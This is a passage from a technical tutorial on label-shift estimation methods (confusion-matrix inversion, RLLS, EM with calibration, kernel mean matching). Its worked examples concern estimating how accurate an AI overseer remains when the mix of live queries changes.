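where A is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of J. Roughly speaking, σ measures how much the label shares respond to the change in the weights that is hardest to see. Halving it quadruples the bound. A classifier that cannot separate two situations at all has σ = 0, and the bound becomes infinite. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the reference share of the rarest situation. This counts against long lists of situations. It also counts against using the pair of situation and correct verdict as the label, since wrong answers to routine questions make up only 8% of the reference set in the example.

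The first term in brackets falls as the reference set grows, and the second falls as live queries accumulate, so neither sample can substitute for the other. The factor ‖w‖² amplifies noise from the reference set more when the shift is large. Here it is 0.5² + 3² = 9.25, mostly because the reference set has only 200 long tasks, which now make up 60% of traffic. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise including each situation equally often when you can choose which examples to label. With 500 of each, ‖w‖² falls to 2.08 and σ rises from 0.154 to 0.347. The part of the standard error that comes from the reference set falls from 2.5 points to 1.7.

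The bound is much too loose for planning sample sizes. It applies only if n > 80 log n / σ², which requires about 35,000 reference examples for the original classifier and 1.6 million for the weakest. The proof gives A = 80, so even with 40,000 reference examples and 40,000 live queries, the bound allows an error of about 3 in weights whose true values are 0.5 and 3. The actual error would be a few hundredths. The bound shows what the error depends on, but a developer who wants to know how large the error is should calculate a standard error or resample the data.

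### Impossible estimates

Inverting the matrix can give estimated shares below 0 or above 1. If the original classifier labels only 8% of live queries "long", the estimated share of long tasks is (0.08 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about −3%. With 100 live queries and a true long-task share of 2%, chance alone would produce a negative estimate more than a quarter of the time. With the weakest classifier, 1,000 examples in each sample and a true share of 60%, the estimate would still fall outside the possible range about 15% of the time.

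A negative weight harms training because it rewards the model for getting those examples wrong. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. Damke and Hüllermeier instead search for the valid mix q that minimises ‖C q − q̂(ẑ)‖², so the shares still add up to one. *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (Fan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes another option, which is to choose the non-negative weights that maximise the likelihood of the observed label counts.

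However, an impossible estimate can also mean that the assumptions are wrong. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) lists inaccurate error rates and a change that isn't label shift among the possible causes. The size of the violation helps to distinguish wrong assumptions from chance. If the classifier labels 5% of 1,000 live queries "long", the result is about five standard errors below the 10% expected from routine questions alone. A gap that large is probably due to a change in the routine questions rather than chance. Clipping the estimate to zero would hide this warning, so a developer should log the raw value first.

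### Situations that look alike

Suppose the developer splits long tasks into coding and browsing, but the classifier gives both the same labels at the same rates. Two columns of C are then identical, so any division of the long tasks between coding and browsing fits the live data equally well. A pseudo-inverse still returns an answer because it picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, but no evidence favors that division over any other. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, which recovers the total but not the division.

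Merging is safe for estimating the mix, but it can make the correction of the overseer inaccurate. Suppose the overseer is 75% accurate on coding and 55% on browsing, and three quarters of the long tasks in the reference set are coding. Its accuracy on the merged class is then 70%, as in the running example. If the live long tasks are half coding and half browsing, its accuracy on them is 65%. The estimate that 60% of live queries are long would still be correct, but overall accuracy would be 77% instead of the predicted 80%. Merging has turned a change in the mix of situations into a change within one situation, which the weights cannot correct. It would be better to merge only situations where the overseer has similar error rates, and to improve the classifier where the rates differ.

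### Shrinking the estimate towards no change

When the estimate is very noisy, using the old mix may be better than correcting for a new one. Lipton and colleagues handle this with a cut-off: if the smallest singular value is too low, they set every weight to 1. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, offer a more gradual solution, known as RLLS. They estimate the change θ = w − 1 instead of the weights themselves, by minimising

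‖Ĵ θ − b̂‖ + Δ ‖θ‖,

where b̂ is the live label shares minus the reference ones. The second term penalises large changes, and in theory Δ should reflect the uncertainty in Ĵ. They leave the norm unsquared because squaring it could shrink large shifts too much. In their experiments, one hundredth of the theoretical penalty worked better, so they recommend treating it as a setting to tune.

A second step shrinks the result again, using ŵ = 1 + λ θ̂ for some λ between 0 and 1. If the first step recovers the true change in the running example, θ is −0.5 for routine questions and 2 for long tasks. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 2, which imply that 40% of live queries are long tasks.

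Unlike the bound for BBSE, the error bound for θ̂ holds at any sample size, and apart from σ it grows only logarithmically with the number of situations. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also derive a rule for when to switch λ from 0 to 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 reference examples and a shift as large as the one in the running example, the rule would turn the correction on after about 11 live queries for the original classifier and about 820 for the weakest. In a test on MNIST digits with 1,000 reference images, where five digits were scarce, they retrained a classifier using different values of λ. Ignoring the weights worked best with very few live images, partial weights with between about 10 and 500, and full weights with more than 1,000. They caution that ignoring the weights beat both RLLS and BBSE in some of their experiments.

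Shrinking towards the old mix makes the overseer look better than it is whenever queries move towards situations it handles badly. In the running example, λ = 0.5 predicts a live accuracy of 85%, when the true figure is 80%. This bias may be acceptable when choosing training weights, where noise is harmful, but a safety estimate should come with the unshrunk figure and its uncertainty.

### Reporting the uncertainty

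Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, give intervals for the weights that are valid at any sample size. They put a confidence interval around each entry of J and each live label share, then keep every set of non-negative weights consistent with some combination of values inside those intervals. They prove that these sets of weights are exactly the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, so standard linear programming can find the smallest and largest value of each weight. The method avoids inverting the matrix, and its intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method that applied elimination directly to the intervals.

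For the original classifier with 1,000 examples in each sample, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.2 for the weight on long tasks. The usual large-sample approximation gives 2.5 to 3.5. The guarantee makes the interval about twice as wide, partly because it requires all six underlying intervals to be correct at once.

Bayesian methods instead produce a probability distribution over possible mixes, as in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023). *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) also lets related classes share information. Its model treats both the confusion matrix and the live mix as unknown, and links similar classes in a graph built from text or image embeddings. The prior favours similar live shares for linked classes. The prior also smooths each column of the confusion matrix, so that classes the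 classifier could plausibly confuse get similar error rates. This should help most when there are many situations and few labelled examples of each.

Kimura tested the graph-smoothed version on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, using about 50 labelled examples per class to measure the matrix. The total absolute error in the estimated shares was 1.62 for BBSE, 0.92 for RLLS and 0.22 for the graph-smoothed version. These numbers need some caution because the same table gives an error of 2.10 for the EM method, which should be impossible. EM always returns a valid mix, and the total absolute difference between two valid mixes cannot exceed 2.

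The choice of prior also matters more for an overseer than it did in those tests. RLLS pulls its estimate towards the reference mix, whereas Kimura's prior pulls it towards equal shares, and these were the same in the experiments because every class was equally common in the reference data. In the running example, with few live queries, RLLS would stay near 20% long tasks, while the graph prior would start from 50%. Linked situations can also move in opposite directions, as when users hand over whole coding projects instead of asking short coding questions. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks in proportion to the sample size, so a poor choice of links does the most harm just after a change, when few live queries have arrived.

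## Estimating the new mix by maximum likelihood and EM

A classifier usually gives each query a probability for every situation, but a confusion matrix uses only counts or averages of those probabilities. Maximum likelihood uses them query by query and picks the live mix that makes the observed queries most probable. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) finds that mix with EM (expectation–maximisation), a general algorithm for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here, the missing data are the situations the live queries belong to.

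### The reweighting formula

If the developer already knew the live mix, Bayes' rule would be enough to correct the classifier's probabilities. Written once for the reference distribution and once for the live one, it says

p(x|z) = p(z|x) p(x) / p(z) and q(x|z) = q(z|x) q(x) / q(z).

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for q(z|x) gives

q(z|x) = w(z) p(z|x) · p(x)/q(x), where w(z) = q(z)/p(z).

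The ratio p(x)/q(x) is unknown, but it is the same for every situation. It therefore cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one:

q(z|x) = w(z) p(z|x) / Σ w(z′) p(z′|x), with the sum over all situations z′.

The correction multiplies each probability by its shift weight and renormalises. In the running example, two thirds of the reference queries labelled "long" are long tasks. With weights of 3 for long tasks and 0.5 for the others, the probability of a long task given that label becomes (3 × 2/3) / (3 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3), or 92%. For a query labelled "routine", the probability of a long task rises from 5% to 25%.

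### The algorithm

The weights depend on the live mix, which is what the developer wants to find. EM gets round this by alternating between the two unknowns:

1. Start with the reference mix as the guess.
2. Reweight every live query's probabilities using the current guess, and renormalise.
3. Average the reweighted probabilities over all live queries. The averages are the new guess.
4. Go back to step 2 until the guess stops changing.

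The table follows the running example, where the only input is the classifier's hard label and 52% of live queries have the label "long".

| Round | Current share of long tasks | Probability of a long task if labelled "long" | Probability of a long task if labelled "routine" | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 37.2% | 82.6% | 11.6% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 88.3% | 17.3% | 54.2% |
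| 4 | 54.2% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 57.0% |
| Limit | 60% | 92.3% | 25% | 60% |

The true share is a fixed point, because 0.52 × 12/13 + 0.48 × 1/4 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. After ten rounds, the estimate is within a tenth of a percentage point of the true share. A weaker classifier makes EM slower. If the classifier labelled 50% of long tasks and 40% of routine questions "long", EM would need about 600 rounds to get that close.

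With hard labels, EM gives the same answer as inverting the confusion matrix whenever the inverse gives a possible mix. When the inverse gives an impossible share, such as the −3% in the previous section, EM converges to 0% instead, which hides the warning. A developer who uses EM should therefore still calculate the raw inverse.

### One peak, sometimes with a flat top

EM raises the likelihood in every round, so it could in principle get stuck on a local peak. Saerens and colleagues warned about this, although it never happened in their simulations. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that it can't happen. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the live queries x₁, x₂, … is

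Σₖ log Σ [q(z)/p(z)] p(z|xₖ).

The log-likelihood is concave in the shares q(z) because the inner sum is linear in them, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum. The log-likelihood is also bounded as long as every situation has a reference share above zero. Any standard convex optimiser will find the same maximum as EM, often faster.

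A concave function can still have a flat top, so many mixes may share the maximum likelihood. Garg and colleagues show that the maximum is unique, given unlimited live queries, if the scores are calibrated and no situation's distribution of scores is a weighted combination of the others'. For calibrated scores, the second condition is equivalent to the soft confusion matrix being invertible, so maximum likelihood doesn't help separate situations that the matrix method can't.

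When the likelihood has a flat top, the estimate EM reaches depends on where it starts. In the earlier example of coding and browsing tasks that the classifier can't tell apart, the reference set has three coding tasks for every browsing task. EM starts from that ratio, and each round multiplies both shares by the same factor, so the estimate stays at three to one whatever the live ratio is. That is easy to mistake for evidence that the balance between coding and browsing hasn't changed.

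EM can also converge slowly. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, report that EM often failed to converge in text classification when there were many classes or the classifier was uncalibrated. They stopped it after 1,000 rounds, so these failures don't contradict the concavity proof. The weak classifier above would need about 850 rounds to meet their stopping rule. More worryingly, EM made the estimated shares worse in the same conditions. It helped only with very few classes and calibrated scores, which is one more reason to keep the list of situations short.

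The likelihood also provides a test of whether the mix has changed. If it hasn't, twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the fitted mix and the reference mix roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of situations minus one. Like Lipton and colleagues, Saerens and colleagues advise correcting only when a test finds a significant change. Unnecessary corrections slightly reduced accuracy in their simulations.

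### What miscalibrated scores do to the estimate

The formula treats p(z|x) as a true probability. In the running example, the probabilities attached to the hard labels, 67% and 5.3%, were right because they came from the reference confusion matrix. A neural network's own scores are often overconfident. The next table shows what happens if the classifier assigns the same labels with different probabilities.

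| Scores | Probability of a long task if labelled "long" | Probability of a long task if labelled "routine" | Estimate when the true share is 20% | Estimate when the true share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 67% | 5.3% | 20% | 60% |
| Overconfident | 95% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Overconfident, then temperature scaling | 82% | 8.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Overconfident, then bias-corrected scaling | 67% | 5.3% | 20% | 60% |

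Overconfident scores pull the estimate towards the plain count of labels, which is 24% in the reference set and 52% among live queries. If every score is 0 or 1, reweighting changes nothing and EM returns the count. Overly cautious scores push the estimate away from the count. With scores of 50% and 10% instead of 67% and 5.3%, the live estimate would be 78%.

Garg and colleagues work out the error exactly for a simple case with two classes that are equally common in the reference set. Suppose the classifier is right with probability r on either class but always states a confidence of c, and the live share of one class is α. Their result implies that the estimated share is wrong by

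|1 − 2α| · |r − c| / |2c − 1|.

A classifier that is right 80% of the time but always states 95% confidence would give an estimate of 70% when the true share is 80%. The error is proportional to both the calibration gap and the size of the shift, so it is largest when the correction matters most. In this symmetric case the error disappears when the mix hasn't changed, but in the running example it remains because the classifier is much more overconfident about one label than the other.

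### Why temperature scaling is not enough

Temperature scaling is a popular way to correct overconfidence. A network produces a raw score ℓ for each class, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a single number T before this conversion. The developer fits T on held-out reference examples. In the running example, the best T is about 1.9.

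The result, in the third row of the table, is worse than no repair. The label "long" needs a large correction, from 95% to 67%, while "routine" needs a small one, from 1% to 5.3%. A single T cannot make both corrections exactly, and it leaves both probabilities too high. The average score for "long" on the reference set is now 26%, although only 20% of the queries are long tasks. EM treats this bias as a change in the mix and would predict a live accuracy of 75% for the overseer instead of 80%. With 1,000 live queries from an unchanged mix, the likelihood-ratio test would almost certainly report a change.

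Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant bᵢ for each class:

p(z = i|x) = exp(ℓᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/T + bⱼ), with the sum over all classes j.

The constants can raise or lower one class relative to another, which T can't do. The correction is exact here because there are only two possible scores. Real scores take many values, so the fit is only approximate.

Alexandari and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images. After temperature scaling, the average predictions on unshifted test images still differed systematically from the true class shares, and the class constants removed most of the difference. In their most severe simulated shifts, with 8,000 images in each sample, EM's median squared error in the weights was 0.0069 with temperature scaling and 0.0002 with bias correction. In the mildest shifts, the errors were 0.0006 and 0.0005, which fits Garg and colleagues'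 formula, in which the error is small when the shift is small.

A developer who chooses a calibration method by the usual measure, expected calibration error, can choose the wrong one. This measure compares a classifier's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. According to Alexandari and colleagues, earlier work found that vector scaling, which also has class constants, tended to do slightly worse on it than temperature scaling. For estimating a mix, a more useful check is to compare the average score for each situation with its true share of the reference set.

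If the two differ, the developer has to choose which one to use as p(z) in the formula. Alexandari and colleagues recommend the average score, and prove that with enough data from an unchanged mix it is the only choice for which EM reports no change. They found that the counted share performed badly without bias correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports instead that the counted share gave better results with uncalibrated or simply calibrated scores. Either can happen in the running example, where the true live weight on long tasks is 3. With the temperature-scaled scores, the average score gives the closer estimate, 2.5 against 4.0 for the counted share. With the raw overconfident scores, the counted share is closer, at 2.7 against 2.2. The choice stops mattering once the scores are calibrated, so it is better to focus on fixing the calibration.

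### Splitting the error in two

Garg and colleagues use a strict definition called canonical calibration. Among all queries that receive the same full list of scores, each situation must occur in a proportion equal to its score. They show that a weaker version, which applies this requirement to each situation's score separately, does not guarantee a correct estimate. With two situations the definitions are equivalent, because one score determines the other.

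If the scores are canonically calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible, the estimate converges to the true weights as live queries accumulate. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a classifier that gives every query an 80% chance of being routine and a 20% chance of being long is perfectly calibrated on the reference set but can't be used to estimate the mix.

When calibration is imperfect, the error has two parts. With m live queries, roughly,

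‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ A / (σ₁ √m) + B · E / σ₂,

where E is the calibration error on the reference distribution, A and B are constants, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how sharply the likelihood curves. Only the first part shrinks as live queries arrive. A million live queries would give the overconfident classifier a very precise estimate of 54%. Reducing E takes labelled reference examples and a calibration method flexible enough to fit the classifier's mistakes.

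The simulations by Saerens and colleagues fit this split. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on data where one class made up 20% of cases. Cutting the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 made the network's probabilities worse and moved the average estimate of that share from about 22% to about 24%. Cutting the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 hardly changed the average estimate, and they concluded that the quality of the estimates doesn't depend strongly on the size of the new data set. But random errors largely cancel in these averages over ten runs, so the averages show bias much better than noise. In the running example, one estimate from 100 live queries has a standard error of about 7 points.

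The analysis also relates EM to the confusion matrix. Replacing each label with the frequency of each situation among reference queries with that label gives scores that are automatically calibrated but very coarse. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, EM with these coarse scores performed about as well as BBSE, so its usual advantage comes from finer scores. The gain can be small. Suppose the classifier also marked each label as sure or unsure, giving a sure "long" to 35% of long tasks and 1% of routine questions, and a sure "routine" to 5% of long tasks and 60% of routine questions. Using all four levels would improve the estimate about as much as collecting 12% more live queries. Finer scores also need more reference examples to calibrate.

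Another estimator, SELSE, may use the data more efficiently than maximum likelihood. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, proves that SELSE has the smallest large-sample variance in a family that includes both EM and the confusion-matrix methods. Chow reports the largest improvements when unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones, as they usually do for an overseer in deployment.

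### When a few queries come from somewhere else

Some live queries will probably belong to no situation on the list. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, gives guarantees for maximum likelihood that hold at finite sample sizes and allow for this. Suppose a share λ of the n live queries comes from any other distribution, and the classifier's probabilities are exact for the k known situations. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

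C · ‖q̂ − q‖² ≤ λ + [k log(n/k) + ξ] / n,

where q is the mix among the remaining queries, the norm adds up the absolute errors in the shares, and C depends on how well separated the situations are. The bound depends on how many stray queries there are, and not on what they look like.

In the running example, if 5% of live queries came from a new situation, the estimate would be between about 56% and 63%, depending on how the classifier labelled them. With the weak classifier described earlier, the same 5% could move the estimate by as much as 27 points. Lecestre presents the result as support for Saerens and colleagues' observation that EM appeared more robust than the confusion matrix. The result shows that EM is robust but doesn't compare the two methods. The constants are also so large that, for two situations, the underlying bound is uninformative until there are more than 70 million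 live queries, so it can't help in choosing a sample size.

### Updating one query at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a variant, LEIP, that replaces the repeated averaging with a single ordered pass. It first accepts the classifier's most confident labels as correct and counts them to get an initial mix. The share of queries accepted this way is the classifier's lowest recognition rate for any class, which would be 80% in the running example. LEIP then takes the remaining queries from most to least confident, reweights each one's scores by the current mix, and updates the mix by adding the top label to the count. Finally, it reweights all the queries' scores by the resulting mix and counts the labels again.

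LEIP works as long as the top label is right after reweighting, even if the probabilities have some errors. It beat EM on two image collections when both methods used bias-corrected scores, but not on MNIST with temperature scaling alone.

But counting top labels discards the uncertainty that EM keeps. Given only the hard labels in the running example, LEIP would return the raw count of 52%, even though the labels' probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A quarter of the live queries labelled "routine" are long tasks, but "routine" is still the best guess for each of them, so LEIP never counts any of them as long. More live queries wouldn't correct this. The method assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but less so for situations that overlap.

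### Scores that a language model states

Instead of training a classifier, a developer might ask a language model how likely a query is to be a long task. The test for calibration is the same whichever source the probabilities come from. For example, 80% of the reference queries to which the model assigns a probability of 80% should be long tasks, and the developer can check this by counting.

A language model's stated probability also depends on an assumption about how common each situation is, which may differ from the developer's. Suppose a language model distinguishes the two situations as well as the classifier does, but its probabilities treat them as equally common. It would output 89% where the calibrated score is 67%, and 18% where it is 5.3%. If the developer ran EM on these numbers with a reference share of 20%, the estimate would be 100% long tasks. With a reference share of 50%,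 which matches the model's assumption, EM would return exactly 60%. Lecestre notes more generally that exact probabilities for some other mix will work, provided the developer divides by that mix. In practice, nobody knows which mix a language model's probabilities assume.

The safest approach is to treat the model's statement as a label. The developer can replace each answer, whether "80%" or "probably long", with the share of long tasks among reference queries that got the same answer. Garg and colleagues use the fact that this always produces calibrated scores, apart from sampling error. If 1,000 reference queries were spread over 20 different answers, each answer would have about 50, and the estimate of a true rate of 67% would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. Merging neighbouring answers reduces the noise but loses detail.

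The prompt must also stay the same. If someone adds a line saying that most users now submit agent tasks, the model may raise its stated probabilities for every query. EM would then apply the shift a second time. Showing the model several live queries at once carries the same risk, because each answer could depend on the current mix.

Stated confidence in a verdict is harder to use than stated confidence about the situation. In the reference set, 6.5% of the answers the overseer passes are wrong, so an overseer that attached a 6.5% chance of error to every pass would be calibrated. But the true rate is 0.6% for routine questions and 36% for long tasks. A developer who ran EM on verdict scores calibrated over the whole reference set would estimate that 28% of live answers are wrong, when 34% are. Calibrating the scores separately within each situation would avoid this error, but the reference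 set would then need enough right and wrong answers in each situation to measure what each score means.

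## Estimating the new mix by matching kernel averages

Kernel matching can estimate the new mix without a situation classifier. The confusion-matrix method needs one, and EM needs one whose probabilities are calibrated. Kernel matching represents each situation by the average of many features of its queries, then finds the mix of situations whose combined average is closest to the average of the live queries. The method began as a correction for covariate shift, where it estimates a separate weight for every reference example. Under label shift, all the examples in a situation share one weight, so it has far fewer weights to estimate.

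### Describing a distribution by its average

Two different sets of queries can have the same average value of a feature. For example, a set in which half the queries are very short and half are very long can have the same average length as a set of medium-length queries. The average squared length would distinguish these two sets, and averages of more features would distinguish other pairs. A kernel mean embedding averages so many features that, with a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same average only if they are identical.

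The list of features Φ(x) can be infinitely long, but nobody has to write it out. The method uses only inner products between feature lists, and a kernel is a function that gives these directly: k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The inner product of two averages is then the average similarity between a query from one set and a query from the other.

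### The estimator

Let μ(z) be the average of Φ(x) over the reference queries in situation z, and μ_live the average over the live queries. Under label shift, with unlimited data, the live average is the per-situation averages weighted by the live mix: μ_live = Σ q(z) μ(z). Sample averages satisfy this only approximately, so the developer chooses the mix that comes closest:

minimise ‖Σ q(z) μ(z) − μ_live‖², subject to q(z) ≥ 0 and Σ q(z) = 1.

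The distance between two such averages is known as the maximum mean discrepancy. Expanding the square and dropping a constant gives

minimise qᵀGq − 2bᵀq,

where G(z, z′) = μ(z)·μ(z′) and b(z) = μ(z)·μ_live. This is a small quadratic problem with one unknown per situation, which standard software solves quickly. The constraints rule out negative shares.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) brought kernel matching to label shift. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Class Ratio Estimation* (Iyer, Nath and Sarawagi, 2014) analysed a nearly identical estimator for a fixed list of classes. The 2014 paper addresses problems such as estimating what fraction of a website's comments are positive, where nobody needs to know which comments are positive.

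### A case with two features

Suppose the only features the developer uses are whether the situation classifier labels a query "long" and whether the user attached a file. Each feature is 1 or 0, so its average is the share of queries that have it. If 60% of live queries are long tasks, 52% of live queries should be labeled "long" and 44% should have a file attached, but a sample of 200 happens to give 50% and 48%.

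| | Routine | Long | Live sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "long" | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| File attached | 20% | 60% | 48% |

Going from all routine to all long moves the pair of averages by (0.7, 0.4). The live sample is (0.40, 0.28) away from all routine. The closest point on the line between the two situations is at

s = (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.28) / (0.7² + 0.4²) = 0.392 / 0.65 = 0.60.

The labels alone would have given 57%, and the attachments alone 70%. If the two features are independent within each situation, adding the second reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 7%. The best mixture still differs from the live average by about 0.045, and a later section uses this gap to test the label-shift assumption.

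The result depends on the scale of the features, so choosing a kernel means choosing how much weight each feature gets. If the developer had coded an attachment as 10 instead of 1, that feature would have dominated the distance and the estimate would have been 70%.

### When the answer is unique

The estimator has a single correct answer if the per-situation averages are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others. With a Gaussian kernel, this holds whenever the situations' query distributions are linearly independent, a condition that any method needs to identify the mix. Kernel matching can therefore separate some situations that a confusion matrix can't, such as the coding and browsing tasks in the earlier example, if the text of their queries differs.

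Checking this condition on data can be misleading. Iyer and colleagues note that the sample averages are linearly independent whenever the examples are all distinct and the kernel is rich enough. The software will therefore return a unique mix even for two situations whose queries have exactly the same distribution. A more informative check is how far apart the averages are compared with the sampling noise.

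Iyer and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true mix as both samples grow. For two situations, their bound on the squared error is proportional to

(R² / S²) · (5/m + 2/n₀ + 2/n₁),

where S is the distance between the two averages, R is the length of the longest feature vector, m is the number of live queries, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of reference examples in each situation. The formula is a good guide to what helps, but it is very loose. With one feature for each of the classifier's two labels and 1,000 queries in each sample, it allows an error of 39 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard error in the same case is 3.4 points.

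### One family of estimators

*Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) shows that the kernel and confusion-matrix methods solve the same problem with different features. If Φ(x) has one entry per situation, equal to 1 for the label the classifier gives and 0 elsewhere, then the averages μ(z) are the columns of the confusion matrix. If shares may be negative, the best fit is then exact and equals the inverse-matrix estimate. Using a kernel's features for Φ(x) instead gives kernel matching.

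Their error bound depends on Δ, a measure of how easily the features distinguish one situation from any mixture of the others. For two situations, Δ is half the squared distance between their averages. The averages are the corners of a shape. The estimator projects the live average onto that shape, and the estimated shares are the weights on the corners that give the projected point. If the corners are close together, a small error in the live average changes the estimated shares a lot. The bound improves on Iyer and colleagues' as the number of situations grows, but with two situations and samples of 1,000, its constants are so large that it doesn't rule out any answer.

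### Live queries from an unknown situation

Dussap and colleagues also consider the case where some live queries belong to no situation in the reference set. The soft version of their method allows the shares to add up to less than one, and the remainder is the estimated share of unknown queries.

For example, suppose 36% of live queries are routine, 54% are long tasks and 10% are of a new kind. Let the average similarity be 0.5 between two routine questions, 0.2 between two long tasks, and 0.05 between one of each. If the new queries have no similarity to either group, the soft version recovers the 36% and 54% exactly, apart from sampling noise, and leaves 10% unassigned. The ordinary version has to make the two shares add up to 100%, so it estimates 38.5% routine questions and 61.5% long tasks. Most of the extra 10% goes to the long tasks because they are less similar to one another.

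The unassigned share is useful for oversight because nobody has measured the overseer's error rates on those queries. The known situations contribute 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.70 = 0.72 to the overseer's accuracy. Its overall accuracy is therefore between 72% and 82%, depending on how it does on the unassigned 10% of queries.

The guarantee for the soft version holds with high probability and has the form

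‖q̂ − q‖ ≤ (1/√λ) · [3εₙ + εₘ + √(2 q₀ εₙ ‖μ₀‖) + ‖Π μ₀‖].

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G, q₀ is the share of unknown queries and μ₀ is their average feature vector. The terms εₙ and εₘ shrink as the reference set and the live sample grow. With unlimited data, only the last term remains. It is the part of μ₀ that some combination of the known situations' averages could reproduce. With a Gaussian kernel, this part is close to zero if the new queries are far from all the old ones, but it can be large if they are similar to the old ones. In the example, if the new queries were as similar to both groups as a long task is, the soft version would estimate the share of long tasks at 64% and leave nothing unassigned.

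Dussap and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five classes and up to 30% contamination. The soft version with a Gaussian kernel was clearly the best of their four methods when the contamination was spread thinly over the whole range or formed a distant cluster, but not when it formed a cluster among the known classes. They then used blood-cell measurements that experts had sorted into ten types, removing one type at a time from the reference data. The soft Gaussian version again performed best, especially when the missing type was common.

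Other features lack this protection. A classifier has to give a stray query one of the existing labels, so the average of its label indicators always looks like one the known situations could have produced. The energy kernel, k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖, did not resist contamination in the experiments either. Dussap and colleagues suspect this is because it can take large values even for inputs far apart.

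Lecestre points out that the guarantee covers only this type of contamination, unlike the maximum-likelihood bound in the previous section. But that bound concerns only the mix among known situations, while the soft kernel method also estimates how much traffic lies outside them. Neither method will detect a new situation that resembles an old one.

### Allowing the situations to change a little

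Zhang and colleagues went beyond label shift by also letting p(x|z) change within limits. One allowed change moves and rescales the features of each class. The developer then searches for the mix and transformation that together make the reference queries match the live ones.

Suppose the only feature is the length of a run, and its distribution has one hump for routine questions and another for long tasks. A change in the mix makes one hump taller and the other shorter. If the long tasks get longer, the second hump moves to the right. The full distribution can show both changes at once, unlike the average length. But the approach can only move and stretch the old humps, so if the long tasks split into two groups, it could not reproduce them, and the search might settle on a wrong mix to compensate. Zhang and colleagues use background knowledge about causes to decide which kind of change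 to expect, but a developer seldom has this knowledge about a new release of the stronger model.

### Matching class shares instead of features

*Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) replaces the long list of features with one number per class. Under label shift, the live density of a query divided by its reference density is q(x)/p(x) = Σ w(z) p(z|x). Dividing by this ratio turns an average over live queries back into an average over reference queries, so the correct weights satisfy

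p(z) = average over live queries of p(z|x) / Σ w(z′) p(z′|x), for every situation z.

The left-hand side is the known reference share. In the running example, with weights of 0.5 and 3, the value averaged on the right-hand side for long tasks is 0.308 for queries labelled "long" and 0.083 for the others. The live average is 0.52 × 0.308 + 0.48 × 0.083 = 0.20, which matches the reference share. Any other mix that contains both situations would give a different average.

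Multiplying both sides by w(z) gives the condition that EM satisfies when it converges, provided every situation has a positive share. Class probability matching is therefore closely related to maximum likelihood, and it also depends on good estimates of p(z|x). The 2023 method estimates p(z|x) with kernel logistic regression, a classifier built on pairwise similarities. *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaption* uses a calibrated neural network instead and keeps the theoretical guarantee of feature matching.

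### Choosing the features

A developer can compare raw text, a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), or the situation classifier's scores. All three are valid because label shift carries over to any fixed function of x, as Damke and Hüllermeier (2026) explain in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*. The function must stay fixed, so a developer who updates the embedding model must recompute the reference averages with the new version.

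Using a function of x can also require a weaker assumption than using x itself. In the running example, x includes the stronger model's answer, which may look different after every release. A developer who embeds only the user's request needs only the requests within each situation to stay the same, even if the answers change. But some situations may be hard to recognise from the request alone, since a short request can start a very long task.

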